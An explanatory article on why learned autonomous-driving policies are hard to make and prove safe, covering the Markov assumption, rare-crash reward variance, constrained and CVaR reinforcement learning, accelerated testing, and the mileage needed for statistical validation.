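# Functional safety of learned driving policies and the non-Markovian behaviour of other road users

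## What are a learned driving policy, functional safety and the Markov assumption?

A driving policy is the part of an automated car that maps what the car senses to what it does next, such as following, giving way, changing lane or braking. Engineers can write a policy as a set of rules, but traffic produces more situations than anyone can list, so many developers now train the policy from data. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, raised two difficulties with such training in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. They pointed out that machine learning optimises average performance, while safety depends on very rare accidents. They also doubted that other road users fit the mathematical model behind most such learning.

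### Sensing, policy and control

Roboticists divide the work of an automated car into sensing, planning and acting. Sensing turns raw sensor data into a model of the surroundings that includes the position of every moving and stationary object, the kerbs and barriers, the drivable paths, and what the signs and traffic lights show. The driving policy does the planning. Acting, or control, converts the planned path and speed into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. The car making these decisions is called the ego vehicle.

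Planning needs separate treatment from sensing because it is much harder to test. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) notes that engineers can check a sensing system offline, against recordings whose contents they already know. A recording is far less useful for testing a policy, because other drivers respond to what the ego vehicle does, and the recording contains only their responses to the car that was there at the time.

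Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, divide planning into route planning (which streets to take), behaviour planning (whether to follow, yield or change lane) and trajectory planning (the car's exact position at each moment over the next few seconds). Shortest-path algorithms already handle route planning well, so learning is of interest mainly for the other two layers. They found that developers of cars on real roads mostly use learned methods only to choose the manoeuvre, and keep conventional methods underneath as a safeguard.

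End-to-end systems blur part of this scheme, since a single network takes in camera images and outputs a plan. The boundary between policy and control remains clearer. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that trajectories have become the dominant output in end-to-end research. A separate controller can follow a trajectory, and a separate check can test whether it would cause a collision or cross the road edge. A steering command alone is hard to check in this way.

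### Reinforcement learning in one lane merge

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, and the only feedback on each attempt is a number called the reward. The 2016 paper used a "double merge" as its example. Cars enter a shared stretch of road from the left and the right, and some of them have to cross to the other side before it ends. The merging area is 100 metres long, and the ego vehicle starts to prepare 300 metres before it. At 16 metres per second, roughly 60 kilometres per hour, the manoeuvre lasts 25 seconds, or 250 steps at ten decisions a second.

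At each step the learner receives a state, *s*. In the double merge, the state contained the lane geometry, the free space, and the position, velocity and heading of every car within 100 metres. The learner chooses an action, *a*, such as speeding up a little or edging towards the lane marking, then receives a reward and the next state. The reward in the 2016 demonstration reflected whether the merge succeeded, how smooth it was, and how comfortable it was for the other vehicles. An episode is one complete run, from the approach to the end of the merging area.

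The policy, written π, maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. In practice it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters to try to maximize the *expected* total reward, the average over all the episodes the policy could produce.

Reinforcement learning relies heavily on two further quantities. The value function V(*s*) is the expected future reward if the car starts in state *s* and follows π. Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected future reward if the car first takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows π.

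Some invented numbers make this concrete. The ego vehicle is near the end of the merging area, with a gap beside it. A completed merge scores +1 and a missed one −1. Moving over now succeeds four times in five, and waiting for a later gap succeeds half the time. Then

Q(*s*, move) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

Q(*s*, wait) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

and a policy that always picks the action with the highest Q moves over.

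### The Markov assumption

In a real problem, the learner isn't given those success rates, and it can't find them by trying every sequence of actions. Even with only three options per step (accelerate, hold, brake), 250 steps allow 3²⁵⁰ sequences, a number with 120 digits.

The usual solution is to model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which Richard Bellman pioneered in the 1950s. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. These probabilities must have the Markov property, which means that, given the present state and action, the past adds nothing to the prediction of the next state. Behaviour can be random and still satisfy this property, as when a driver brakes on the toss of a coin. The property fails when a driver brakes because of something that happened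 ten seconds ago and left no trace in the present state.

With the Markov property in place, Q obeys a short equation:

Q(*s*, *a*) = immediate reward + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × V(*s*′)

The sum runs over all possible next states. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities. V(*s*′) depends only on *s*′, not on how the car got there, so what the learner learns about *s*′ on one visit applies to every other visit. The learner can therefore work backwards from the end of the merge, using the values of later states to calculate those of the states one step earlier, until each action has a single number that accounts for the remaining 25 seconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues regard this as the model's key advantage, that it lets us "couple all the future into the present". It turns a problem about long sequences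 into something close to ordinary supervised learning, in which each choice has its own score.

If the Markov property fails, the equation can't use a single value V(*s*′), because the expected return from *s*′ depends on what came before it. The learner then needs a value for every history instead of every state, but hardly any 25-second stretch of traffic repeats exactly.

### Imitation learning, and how current systems combine the two

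Imitation learning needs neither a reward nor the Markov assumption. Developers collect pairs of states and human actions, then train the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Data is plentiful, and developers don't have to define good driving.

A policy trained to imitate human drivers cannot match them all closely, because different people, and even the same person on two occasions, act differently in the same situation. The small mismatches add up when the policy drives. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that sits slightly off the centre of its lane, drifts a little more at each step and ends up off the drivable area. Recordings of competent drivers contain few recoveries from such a position, so the policy has had little chance to learn how to recover. A close match to human driving also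 does not guarantee good driving, since two trajectories can be equally far from the human one although only one of them involves needless hard braking.

Reinforcement learning deals with this more directly, because the policy trains on the consequences of its own errors. But it requires somebody to define a reward and provide a place where crashes do no harm, which in practice means a simulator.

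The two methods work well together. The 2016 demonstration used imitation to get a reasonable starting point, then reinforcement learning in simulation, and ten years later this order is common. Yang and colleagues describe imitation followed by "post-training", in which developers refine the policy by reinforcement learning, by copying a stronger teacher model, or by comparing pairs of manoeuvres. Some systems instead leave the network unchanged and select among its candidate trajectories while driving. Imitation still supplies most of the training signal. Guan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is most useful as a complement to imitation, for interacting with other traffic and recovering from the policy's own mistakes.

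*OPTED* (2026) combines imitation and reinforcement learning in several steps. A teacher model learns by reinforcement from a map and boxes that mark the surrounding objects, so its training doesn't require simulated camera images. The teacher then corrects a camera-based student, already trained by imitation, while the student drives in simulation. Driving scores rose by a factor of 1.6 for one student model and 9.5 for another, and the method needed roughly a thousandth of the simulator interactions that direct reinforcement learning took to reach the same performance. The training and testing took place in reconstructions of real drives, so the results are evidence about training efficiency more than about road safety.

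Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines the methods at a much larger scale. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the company once relied heavily on recordings of manual driving. It now also trains its policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, with a separate model, the Critic, to evaluate the driving, and uses experience from its driverless fleet. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the simulator has to be "closed-loop" because the surrounding traffic in a plain replay does not react to the ego vehicle, so the policy cannot learn what its actions cause. Waymo also runs a second onboard system that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), the company warned about competitors' growing reliance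 on single end-to-end systems. Waymo has a commercial interest in that comparison, and its posts give no figures for how much of its safety record comes from imitation, reinforcement learning or the checking system.

### Functional safety

ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour of those systems. The vocabulary part of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, and a failure as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. The fault may be random, like a worn-out connection in a radar unit, or systematic, like a software bug. For each hazard, engineers rate the severity of the harm, the exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the failure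 would matter) and the controllability (whether the people involved could still avert the harm). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that only the worst combinations of these ratings receive the strictest integrity level, ASIL D, and most low-risk ones receive none.

A learned policy can cause a crash without setting off any part of this chain. Suppose that in the merge every sensor works, the computer runs the network exactly as its developers built it, and the steering responds correctly. The network still puts the car into a gap that is too short, because few gaps like it occurred in training. The part of the standard on the concept phase, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems from its scope, and this crash is a problem of nominal performance.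 The 2011 edition noted that an incorrect specification is a source of failure, and an engineer might have counted a badly chosen reward as one, but the 2018 edition dropped the note. A companion standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from functions that are inadequate without being faulty.

The 2016 paper uses the term more loosely. There, guaranteeing functional safety means ensuring that the car does not cause accidents, by staying on the road and keeping clear of other vehicles. This usage seems to have been normal at Mobileye, whose web page *Driving Policy* explains the need to "guarantee functional safety" as wanting the car to drive safely. In the 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and the same two colleagues distinguish functional safety, in the ISO sense, from *nominal* safety, meaning that the car makes safe decisions when all its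 hardware and software run without error. In these later terms, the 2016 paper is about nominal safety.

### The two concerns of 2016

The first concern is that reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, which an event as rare as an accident barely changes. A policy that merges aggressively and very occasionally crashes can therefore outscore a more defensive one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that correcting this with a larger penalty for crashes makes the reward so erratic that learning becomes unmanageable. The second concern is that the Markov assumption may not hold. The motion of the ego vehicle itself is "clearly Markovian", they write, but the next state also depends on drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, whose behaviour is "not necessarily Markovian". If it is not, the equation for Q is no longer justified, and neither are the many algorithms that rely on it.

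The invented merge from earlier shows the problem. The ego vehicle can either wait or move over in front of a car in the next lane. Suppose the driver of that car on Monday is about to yield, but a different driver on Tuesday, in the same position and at the same speed, is not. A state made of positions and speeds is identical on both days, so Q(*s*, move) is 0.6 on both. That figure came from a success rate of four in five, which we can now read as the share of drivers who yield. But moving over is worth +1 with Monday's driver and −1 with Tuesday's, when waiting would be better, at 0.

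The Markov property fails here because the past would have supplied some of the information missing from the present state. Missing information alone would not break it. Monday's driver had been easing off for several seconds, while Tuesday's had twice sped up to close a gap in front of another car. Anyone who had watched both would predict different next moves from the same present state, but under the Markov property those predictions would be the same. A policy that chooses by Q over present positions and speeds alone moves over on both days. To account for the difference, engineers can add recent movements to the state, or treat the driver's intention as a hidden variable to estimate (a partially observable MDP).

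## Why does a large penalty for crashes not make a policy safe?

In the invented merge example, a completed merge scored +1 and a missed one −1, and no car crashed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the obvious way to teach a policy to avoid crashes, which is to score each crash −*r*, with *r* much larger than 1. They object to how large *r* would have to be.

### How large the penalty has to be

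Let *p* be the probability that an episode ends in a crash, and let every other episode score between −1 and 1. Call the total reward of an episode its return, R. Then

E[R] = −*pr* + (1 − *p*) × (average return of the episodes without a crash)

so crashes affect the expected return only through the term −*pr*.

In an invented example, a defensive policy completes 80% of its merges and never crashes, so its expected return is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An aggressive policy completes 95% but crashes once in a million merges (*p* = 10⁻⁶). Its expected return would be 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 without the crashes, and with *r* = 1,000 they lower this by only 0.001. Its return is still much higher, so training favours it. The defensive policy has the higher return only if *pr* exceeds the difference of 0.3, which requires a penalty above 300,000.

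The 2016 paper aims for a much lower crash probability, around 10⁻⁹. If a policy crashes with that probability but gains the same 0.3 in ordinary return, *r* must exceed 300 million for training to reject it. Ordinary returns can differ by at most 2, so a penalty above 2/*p* is always enough. The paper states the requirement as *r* ≫ 1/*p*.

### What the penalty does to the variance

The paper's Lemma 3 gives a lower limit on the variance of the return:

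Var[R] ≥ *pr*² − (*pr* + (1 − *p*))²

The proof uses the fact that variance is the average of the squared return minus the square of the average return. Crashes alone contribute *pr*² to the average of the squares. The average return is at most *pr* + (1 − *p*) from zero, so the subtracted term is at most (*pr* + (1 − *p*))². When *p* is tiny and *r* is at least 1/*p*, the first term dominates and the variance is roughly *pr*².

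If *p* = 10⁻⁹ and *r* = 10⁹, then *pr*² is 10⁹ and the term to subtract is only about 4. The standard deviation is therefore about 32,000, while ordinary returns lie between −1 and 1. The standard error of an average over *n* episodes is the standard deviation divided by √*n*, so reducing it to 0.1 takes about 10¹¹ episodes. At 25 seconds per merge, evaluating a single policy would take roughly 80,000 years of merging, and training has to compare many policies.

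A larger penalty doesn't reduce the relative error in the crash term. Those 10¹¹ episodes contain about 100 crashes, and a random count of 100 typically varies by about 10, so the term is uncertain by about 10% whatever *r* is. Multiplying *r* by ten multiplies both the term and its error by ten.

Smaller samples are misleading as well as noisy. A million episodes have a 99.9% probability of containing no crash, and the average then does not reflect the risk of one. In the remaining cases, a single crash lowers the average by 1,000.

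Lemma 3 concerns the return, whereas training needs the gradient, meaning how the expected return changes with each parameter of the network. Policy-gradient methods estimate it from sampled episodes. For each episode they work out which change of parameters would make the actions taken more probable, multiply that change by R, and average the results. A return of −10⁹ therefore produces a step about a billion times larger than an ordinary episode does. (Long episodes add variance of their own, which belongs with learning without the Markov assumption.)

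### Why subtracting a baseline does not remove the problem

The standard way to reduce noise in a policy gradient is to subtract a number, the baseline, from R before multiplying. This leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action the policy is about to take. It works well when all returns share a large constant. For example, subtracting 1,000 turns returns of 1,001 and 999 into 1 and −1.

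Subtracting the average return, around −1, as a baseline does little to stabilize the returns, because only episodes with a crash carry the penalty. Ordinary episodes end up between 0 and 2, and a crash stays at about −10⁹. A better baseline could vary with the situation and predict a low return wherever a crash is likely. But the learner would have to estimate this baseline from the same returns, in which crashes hardly ever appear. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that it would be as unstable as the returns themselves.

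### Making crashes more common in training

The paper adds that a learner must sample an average of 1/*p* episodes to encounter one crash, and presents this as a lower bound for any algorithm that optimises expected reward. The bound applies when the learner samples ordinary traffic with a policy that is already very safe. But a policy isn't that safe when training starts, and a simulator can generate traffic that differs from ordinary traffic.

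An untrained policy crashes so often that even a small penalty is informative. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, trained a standard learner in the CARLA driving simulator with a reward for speed and a penalty for collisions. It crashed in practically every training episode on five of six tasks, and in about 95% of them on the sixth. Learning from the penalty becomes harder as the policy improves and crashes become rarer. If it takes about 100 crashes to tell whether a change has helped, the learner needs 1,000 episodes when the probability of a crash per episode, *p*, is 0.1, and 10¹¹ when *p* is 10⁻⁹. What it learned earlier still helps, but the remaining crashes tend to happen in situations it has rarely met.

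Importance sampling makes crashes more common in simulation. Suppose developers make the simulated traffic so dangerous that one episode in 100 ends in a crash, instead of one in a billion. To keep the average correct, they multiply the return of each crash by the ratio of its real probability to its simulated one, here 10⁻⁷. A crash then counts as −100 and happens once in 100 episodes, so it still contributes −1 to the average. But the variance drops from 10⁹ to about 100, so 10,000 episodes give the standard error that previously required 10¹¹ episodes.

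This ideal case assumes that the developers know the ratio. For a whole episode, the ratio is a product over everything the other road users did, so small errors multiply. If a model of other drivers is off by 2% in the same direction at each of 250 steps, the ratio is wrong by a factor of about 140. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, point out that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which they say is why most vehicle tests based on it cover only short scenes with few moving objects. So 1/*p* does not limit every learner, but avoiding that limit through importance sampling requires a very accurate model of traffic.

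Liu and Feng also propose training only on critical events, meaning crashes and near misses. They assume that normal driving adds noise to the safety gradient but, on average, no information, so nothing is lost by dropping it. If critical events make up a millionth of the data, their theorem gives a millionfold reduction in variance. But that figure requires the gradient terms to be about as large in normal driving as in critical events. With a crash penalty of 10⁹, the terms from crashes are far larger, so almost all the variance comes from crashes and discarding normal driving removes very little of it. The proposal therefore suits moderate penalties and can't make the enormous penalty required by the 2016 argument workable.

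Other researchers train policies in simulated traffic that they have made more hostile. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, train the policy alongside an adversary that can make only a limited number of disturbances and learns to use them at the few moments when they can cause a collision. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) alters objects in a scene, choosing them according to how the current policy behaves, and reports strong safety scores after about 4 million simulated kilometres. Unless developers correct for how often such situations occur on real roads, this training optimises the average over traffic that is more hostile than real traffic. That may well be good for safety, but the balance between caution and progress then depends partly on how hostile the developers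 happened to make the traffic.

### Penalising near misses

A near-miss penalty gives the learner a signal before a crash happens. If near misses are 10,000 times as common as crashes, with a probability of 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻⁹, then by the same reasoning as before, a penalty of about 10⁵ is enough to make them matter. The variance is then about 10⁵ instead of 10⁹, and 10⁷ episodes suffice instead of 10¹¹.

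*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes what can happen without such a signal. When an obstacle blocks the road, the policy loses a little reward for every moment without progress. A human driver would wait, but the policy may hit the obstacle because the accumulated penalty for waiting eventually exceeds the single penalty for a collision. Raising the collision penalty only delays this.

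Their alternative surrounds every other road user with an elliptical risk field. The penalty is near its maximum where contact is unavoidable and fades almost to nothing at a comfortable distance. One version of the field uses fixed distances, while another accounts for speeds and accelerations using an extension of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's formal rules for safe distances. They also stopped penalising episodes that run out of time, because waiting is sometimes the right thing to do.

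At simulated intersections without traffic lights, this reward lowered collision rates by an average of 21% compared with baseline rewards, across different traffic densities. This result does not show that the reward would still help when crashes are already very rare.

Penalising near misses may not solve the problem. A near-miss penalty reduces crashes to the extent that the same behaviour causes both near misses and crashes. Following too closely causes both, and a policy can learn to avoid it from thousands of close calls. But the penalty adds no information about crashes that happen without earlier close calls, such as hitting a child who runs out from behind a van. The penalty must also be weighted, and if the weight is too large, the policy learns to keep the car stationary. Abouelazm and colleagues give progress and risk equal priority for that reason.

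### Putting a limit on expected cost

Constrained reinforcement learning avoids having to choose *r* by hand. It keeps safety out of the reward and records it as a separate cost, for example 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. If J_R is the expected total reward and J_C the expected total cost, the task is to

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ *d*

where *d* is the limit that the developers choose. The usual solution method combines the two into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

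L = J_R − λ(J_C − *d*)

Training alternates between two steps. It adjusts the policy to increase L, then adjusts the multiplier λ according to the measured cost:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(measured J_C − *d*))

Here α is a small step size. λ rises while the cost is above the limit, which increases the penalty for crashes, and falls once the cost is below the limit, so that training gives reward more weight again.

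With a cost of 1 per crash, J_C is *p*, and λ takes the place of *r*. The method therefore finds a suitable penalty automatically, but it still has to measure *p*. Suppose *d* is 10⁻⁹ and each training batch has 1,000 episodes. Nearly every batch contains no crash, so λ decreases very slightly. When a batch contains one crash, its measured cost is 10⁻³, a million times the limit, so the problem described in Lemma 3 also arises here.

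The benefit is inconsistent at the much higher crash rates of published experiments. Yan and colleagues compared a Lagrangian learner with the penalty-only learner described above. In the adversarial versions of their tasks, neighbouring cars sometimes force their way into the ego vehicle's lane.

| Task | Collision-free test episodes, crash penalty only | Collision-free test episodes, Lagrangian |
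|---|---|---|
| Two-lane driving | 8.6% | 96.9% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 57.1% |
| Exiting | 62.1% | 40.0% |
| Two-lane driving, adversarial | 5.0% | 37.9% |
| Merging, adversarial | 62.0% | 48.7% |
| Exiting, adversarial | 27.5% | 64.2% |

The Lagrangian learner was safer on three tasks and less safe on the other three. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also used CARLA and found a collision rate of 0.262 for an ordinary policy-gradient learner and 0.233 for its Lagrangian version. Their method, which derives costs from traffic rules written in temporal logic, reached 0.143. These differences are weak evidence because each method had only three training runs and the results overlapped widely. The first two methods also completed less than a tenth of their routes on average.

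### Looking at the worst outcomes instead of the average

Risk-sensitive methods change what the learner optimises. The most common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share β of outcomes. With β = 0.25, the learner optimises the average over the worst quarter of its episodes and ignores the rest.

Whether CVaR helps with rare disasters depends on how rare they are. For the two invented policies, the worst quarter of the defensive policy's episodes consists mostly of missed merges and averages −0.6. The worst quarter of the aggressive policy's episodes contains fewer missed merges and averages about 0.6, even with the crashes included. The aggressive policy therefore scores higher on CVaR at this level, by an even larger margin than on the plain average. The crash term in CVaR is −*pr*/β, so a β of 0.25 only increases its size from 0.001 to 0.004. Crashes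 would dominate without a huge *r* only if β were close to *p*, and then almost all episodes would give the learner no information.

Developers can also apply CVaR to the cost. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) does this by limiting the average cost of the worst episodes. If the only cost is 1 for a crash, the average over the worst fraction β of episodes is *p*/β, where *p* is the crash probability, so limiting the average to *b* is the same as limiting *p* to β*b*. CVaR is more useful when costs are graded. In the navigation study, a robot starts to incur cost at a danger distance, which is larger than the collision distance, so it can learn from differences among its worst episodes.

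Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, used CVaR with β = 0.25 at a simulated intersection without traffic lights. They compared two versions of their system with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with a Lagrangian method, and trained each three times. With soft actor-critic, 21.1% of episodes ended in a collision or a traffic violation, compared with 12.4% for the Lagrangian method and 4.5% and 5.8% for the two versions of their system. In denser traffic with unprotected left turns, the rates were 35.3% for soft actor-critic, 23.1% for the Lagrangian method, and 7.9% and 8.8% for their system.

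The Lagrangian result is less of an improvement than it looks, because the method largely replaced violations with getting stuck. It got stuck in 13.1% of episodes, against 3.5% for the standard algorithm, and both reached their destination about 75% of the time. The lower figures for the full system don't isolate the effect of CVaR, because that system also included a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and corrects it if necessary.

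In this experiment, a collision subtracted 50 points and reaching the destination added 50. A penalty this modest is informative as long as one episode in five, or even one in twenty, goes wrong. The 2016 argument is about policies tens of millions of times safer than that, and no experiment of this size can test it at that level of safety.

### Why an average is not a promise about one trip

Even a policy that meets its limit on crashes can be certain to crash in a particular situation. Suppose the limit is one crash per 1,000 trips, and the policy handles everything well except a cyclist who swerves around a parked van. If that happens on one trip in 1,000 and always ends in a collision, the policy meets the limit exactly while giving that cyclist no protection. In a town where such swerves are ten times as common, the same policy would crash at ten times the limit.

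Setting the limit to zero would rule this out in theory, but the learner can only check the limit against the episodes it has sampled, and a policy that will crash once in a billion merges will almost always pass. Yan and colleagues warn that constraints on expected cost can still permit violations, especially early in training or when traffic differs from that seen in training. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) combined a cost constraint with a mechanism that screens out unsafe actions, and still didn't reach zero collisions in simulation.

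The safety condition can protect every trip only if it applies to each planned movement rather than to an average over many. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore moved it out of the learned part of the policy.

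## How much driving would show that a learned policy is safe?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that if a developer trains a policy on whatever reward works best, driving it afterwards and counting the crashes is not a feasible way to check its safety against very rare accidents. The check takes too many miles, and the developer has to drive them all again after every change to the software.

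### What a record without accidents rules out

Let *p* now be the probability of a fatal accident in one hour of driving. If the hours are independent of one another, the probability of driving *n* hours without such an accident is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 2017 paper sets *n* to 1/*p*, enough driving for one accident on average. It proves that the probability of seeing no accidents is then at least e⁻², or about 14%, for any *p* below 0.1. This bound is loose, since for small *p* the probability is almost exactly e⁻¹, or about 37%.

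In the paper's example, developers want an accident probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but their car's actual probability is 10⁻⁸. If they drive it for 10⁸ hours, the chance that they see no accident is more than a third. In that case, their record would look the same as that of a car that never has accidents, and no analysis of those hours could reveal that the car is ten times as dangerous as they intended.

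Statisticians use the same formula to calculate an upper limit on the event rate from a clean record. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after *n* hours without an event, the 95% upper limit on the hourly rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, the probability of at least one event in those hours would be above 95%. With one event in *n* hours, the limit is about 4.7/*n*.

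Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, had applied this reasoning to automated cars a year earlier, in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car's death rate is no higher, a developer would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. This would take a test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, twelve and a half years. That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, with nearly a hundred deaths.

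### Where the thirty billion miles come from

The 2017 paper puts the fatality rate for human drivers at 10⁻⁶ per hour and assumes that society will accept machines only if they are a thousand times safer, at 10⁻⁹. This target comes from the reliability of airbags and from aviation standards, and the paper compares it to the probability that a wing spontaneously comes off an aircraft in flight. The paper concludes that a developer would need about 10⁹ hours of driving, or roughly thirty billion miles.

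By the rule of three, a billion hours without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Showing with the same confidence that the policy meets the target would take three billion hours, or ninety billion miles at 30 mph. Waymo has 4,488 driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If they all drove nonstop, they would need about 76 years to log that many hours.

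The amount of driving needed therefore depends heavily on the target, which Mobileye itself proposed. At the paper's figure for human drivers, showing parity takes only three million hours, or 90 million miles, without a death, and a large company can drive that far. (RAND's answer is about three times larger because its human death rate per mile is about three times lower.) So the argument is very strong against trying to demonstrate a thousandfold improvement by driving, but much weaker against trying to show only that a car is no worse than human drivers.

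### Why a software change restarts the count

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that changing even one line of planning code creates a new system for validation purposes. This is because a driving policy affects which situations it meets. If an update makes the ego vehicle leave a slightly longer gap in front, more drivers will cut into that gap. The old version seldom met such cut-ins, so its mileage provides little evidence of how the new version handles them.

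Some earlier evidence can remain useful after an update. Suppose engineers know that an update changes the car's behaviour in only 1% of its driving time. To keep the risk from that part below 10⁻⁹ per hour of *all* driving, they have to show a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour of *affected* driving. That takes 3 × 10⁷ clean hours in the affected situations instead of 3 × 10⁹ hours overall. This is still a lot of driving, and the reduction depends on knowing in advance which situations the update affects. With a neural network, a small change to the parameters may alter behaviour in almost any situation.

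### Testing in traffic that causes more crashes

Most driving is uneventful, so most test miles provide very little information about accidents. Accelerated testing replaces them with simulated traffic in which dangerous situations are much more common. It then corrects the crash rate by importance sampling, which weights each crash by its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the simulation.

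The best-known version is dense reinforcement learning, which Feng, Sun and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023 as *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. The learner controls the traffic around the car under test. The method starts from a model of ordinary driving, which gives the probability of each manoeuvre by the other cars. The simulated cars follow this model most of the time, but at critical moments a trained policy makes some of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. To train that policy, the researchers delete the uneventful states from the data and join the critical ones together. Liu and Feng proposed the same idea for training the driving policy itself.

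Leaving the ordinary moments unchanged also makes the correction much more reliable. The ratio is 1 wherever the simulated cars follow the ordinary model, so only the critical moments affect the product. A 2% error at each step, which made the ratio wrong by a factor of about 140 over 250 steps, makes it wrong by only about 10% if only five moments are critical. Feng and colleagues also tried the method with a real car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles. They reported that their tests were between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary simulated traffic. At that rate, a billion hours of testing would take between ten thousand and a million hours.

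*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extends the method by using dense reinforcement learning to generate test traffic that adapts to the car being tested, because traffic that is dangerous for one car may be harmless to another. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that learned methods can actively expose failures, and proposes risk fields to provide more frequent and more interpretable feedback.

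Finding failures is easier than measuring how often they happen, as a small experiment shows. In *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020) trained a simulated pedestrian to cause trouble for an approaching car at a crossing. At each step the pedestrian chose a speed of up to 10 metres per second. It earned a reward of 2 whenever the car was closer than the safe distance under Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and lost 2 when the car kept its distance. The researchers then treated the share of scenarios that the car handled correctly as the probability that the system meets its specification.

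That fraction can't be used as a failure rate for real roads. The pedestrian was being trained to make the car fail, so the fraction depends on how long the training lasted and how well it went. Karunakaran and colleagues also did not weight the scenarios by how often real pedestrians behave like this, and very few can run at 10 metres per second. The experiment is useful for finding weaknesses, but estimating risk from it would require the correction that dense reinforcement learning applies, and therefore a trustworthy model of ordinary behaviour.

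Both methods also treat traffic as a Markov decision process. Dense reinforcement learning works by editing such a process, and the simulated pedestrian's state contained only its speed and distance relative to the car. This can bias the estimate. Suppose that one driver in five never lets anybody merge and the rest always do. If the ego vehicle tries three times to merge ahead of the same driver, it has a 20% chance of being refused all three times. In a Markov model whose state contains only positions and speeds, each attempt has an independent 20% chance of refusal, so the chance of three refusals is 0.8%. If a crash tends to happen only after three refusals, the model underestimates its probability by a factor of 25, and simulating more driving will not correct the error.

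Developers can restore the Markov property by adding the driver's character to the state, but then they need to know which characters exist and how common they are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised a more general version of this objection in 2017. They accepted that a realistic simulator would remove the need for new road miles, but thought that validating the simulator would be even harder than building a safe car. Accelerated testing greatly reduces the amount of testing needed to measure the crash rate in a given model of traffic, but it doesn't show whether the model is realistic.

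### What the public road record shows

When the 2017 paper came out, no company had driven enough to test the argument against real driving data. Waymo now has by far the largest driving record. On its safety data page, it reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crash rate with that of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, and adjusts the human rate to give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

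The counts in this table were calculated from the differences and percentages on that page. The intervals were calculated with the exact Poisson method that Waymo says it uses for its crash rates, on the assumption that the human rate is known exactly.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
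| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

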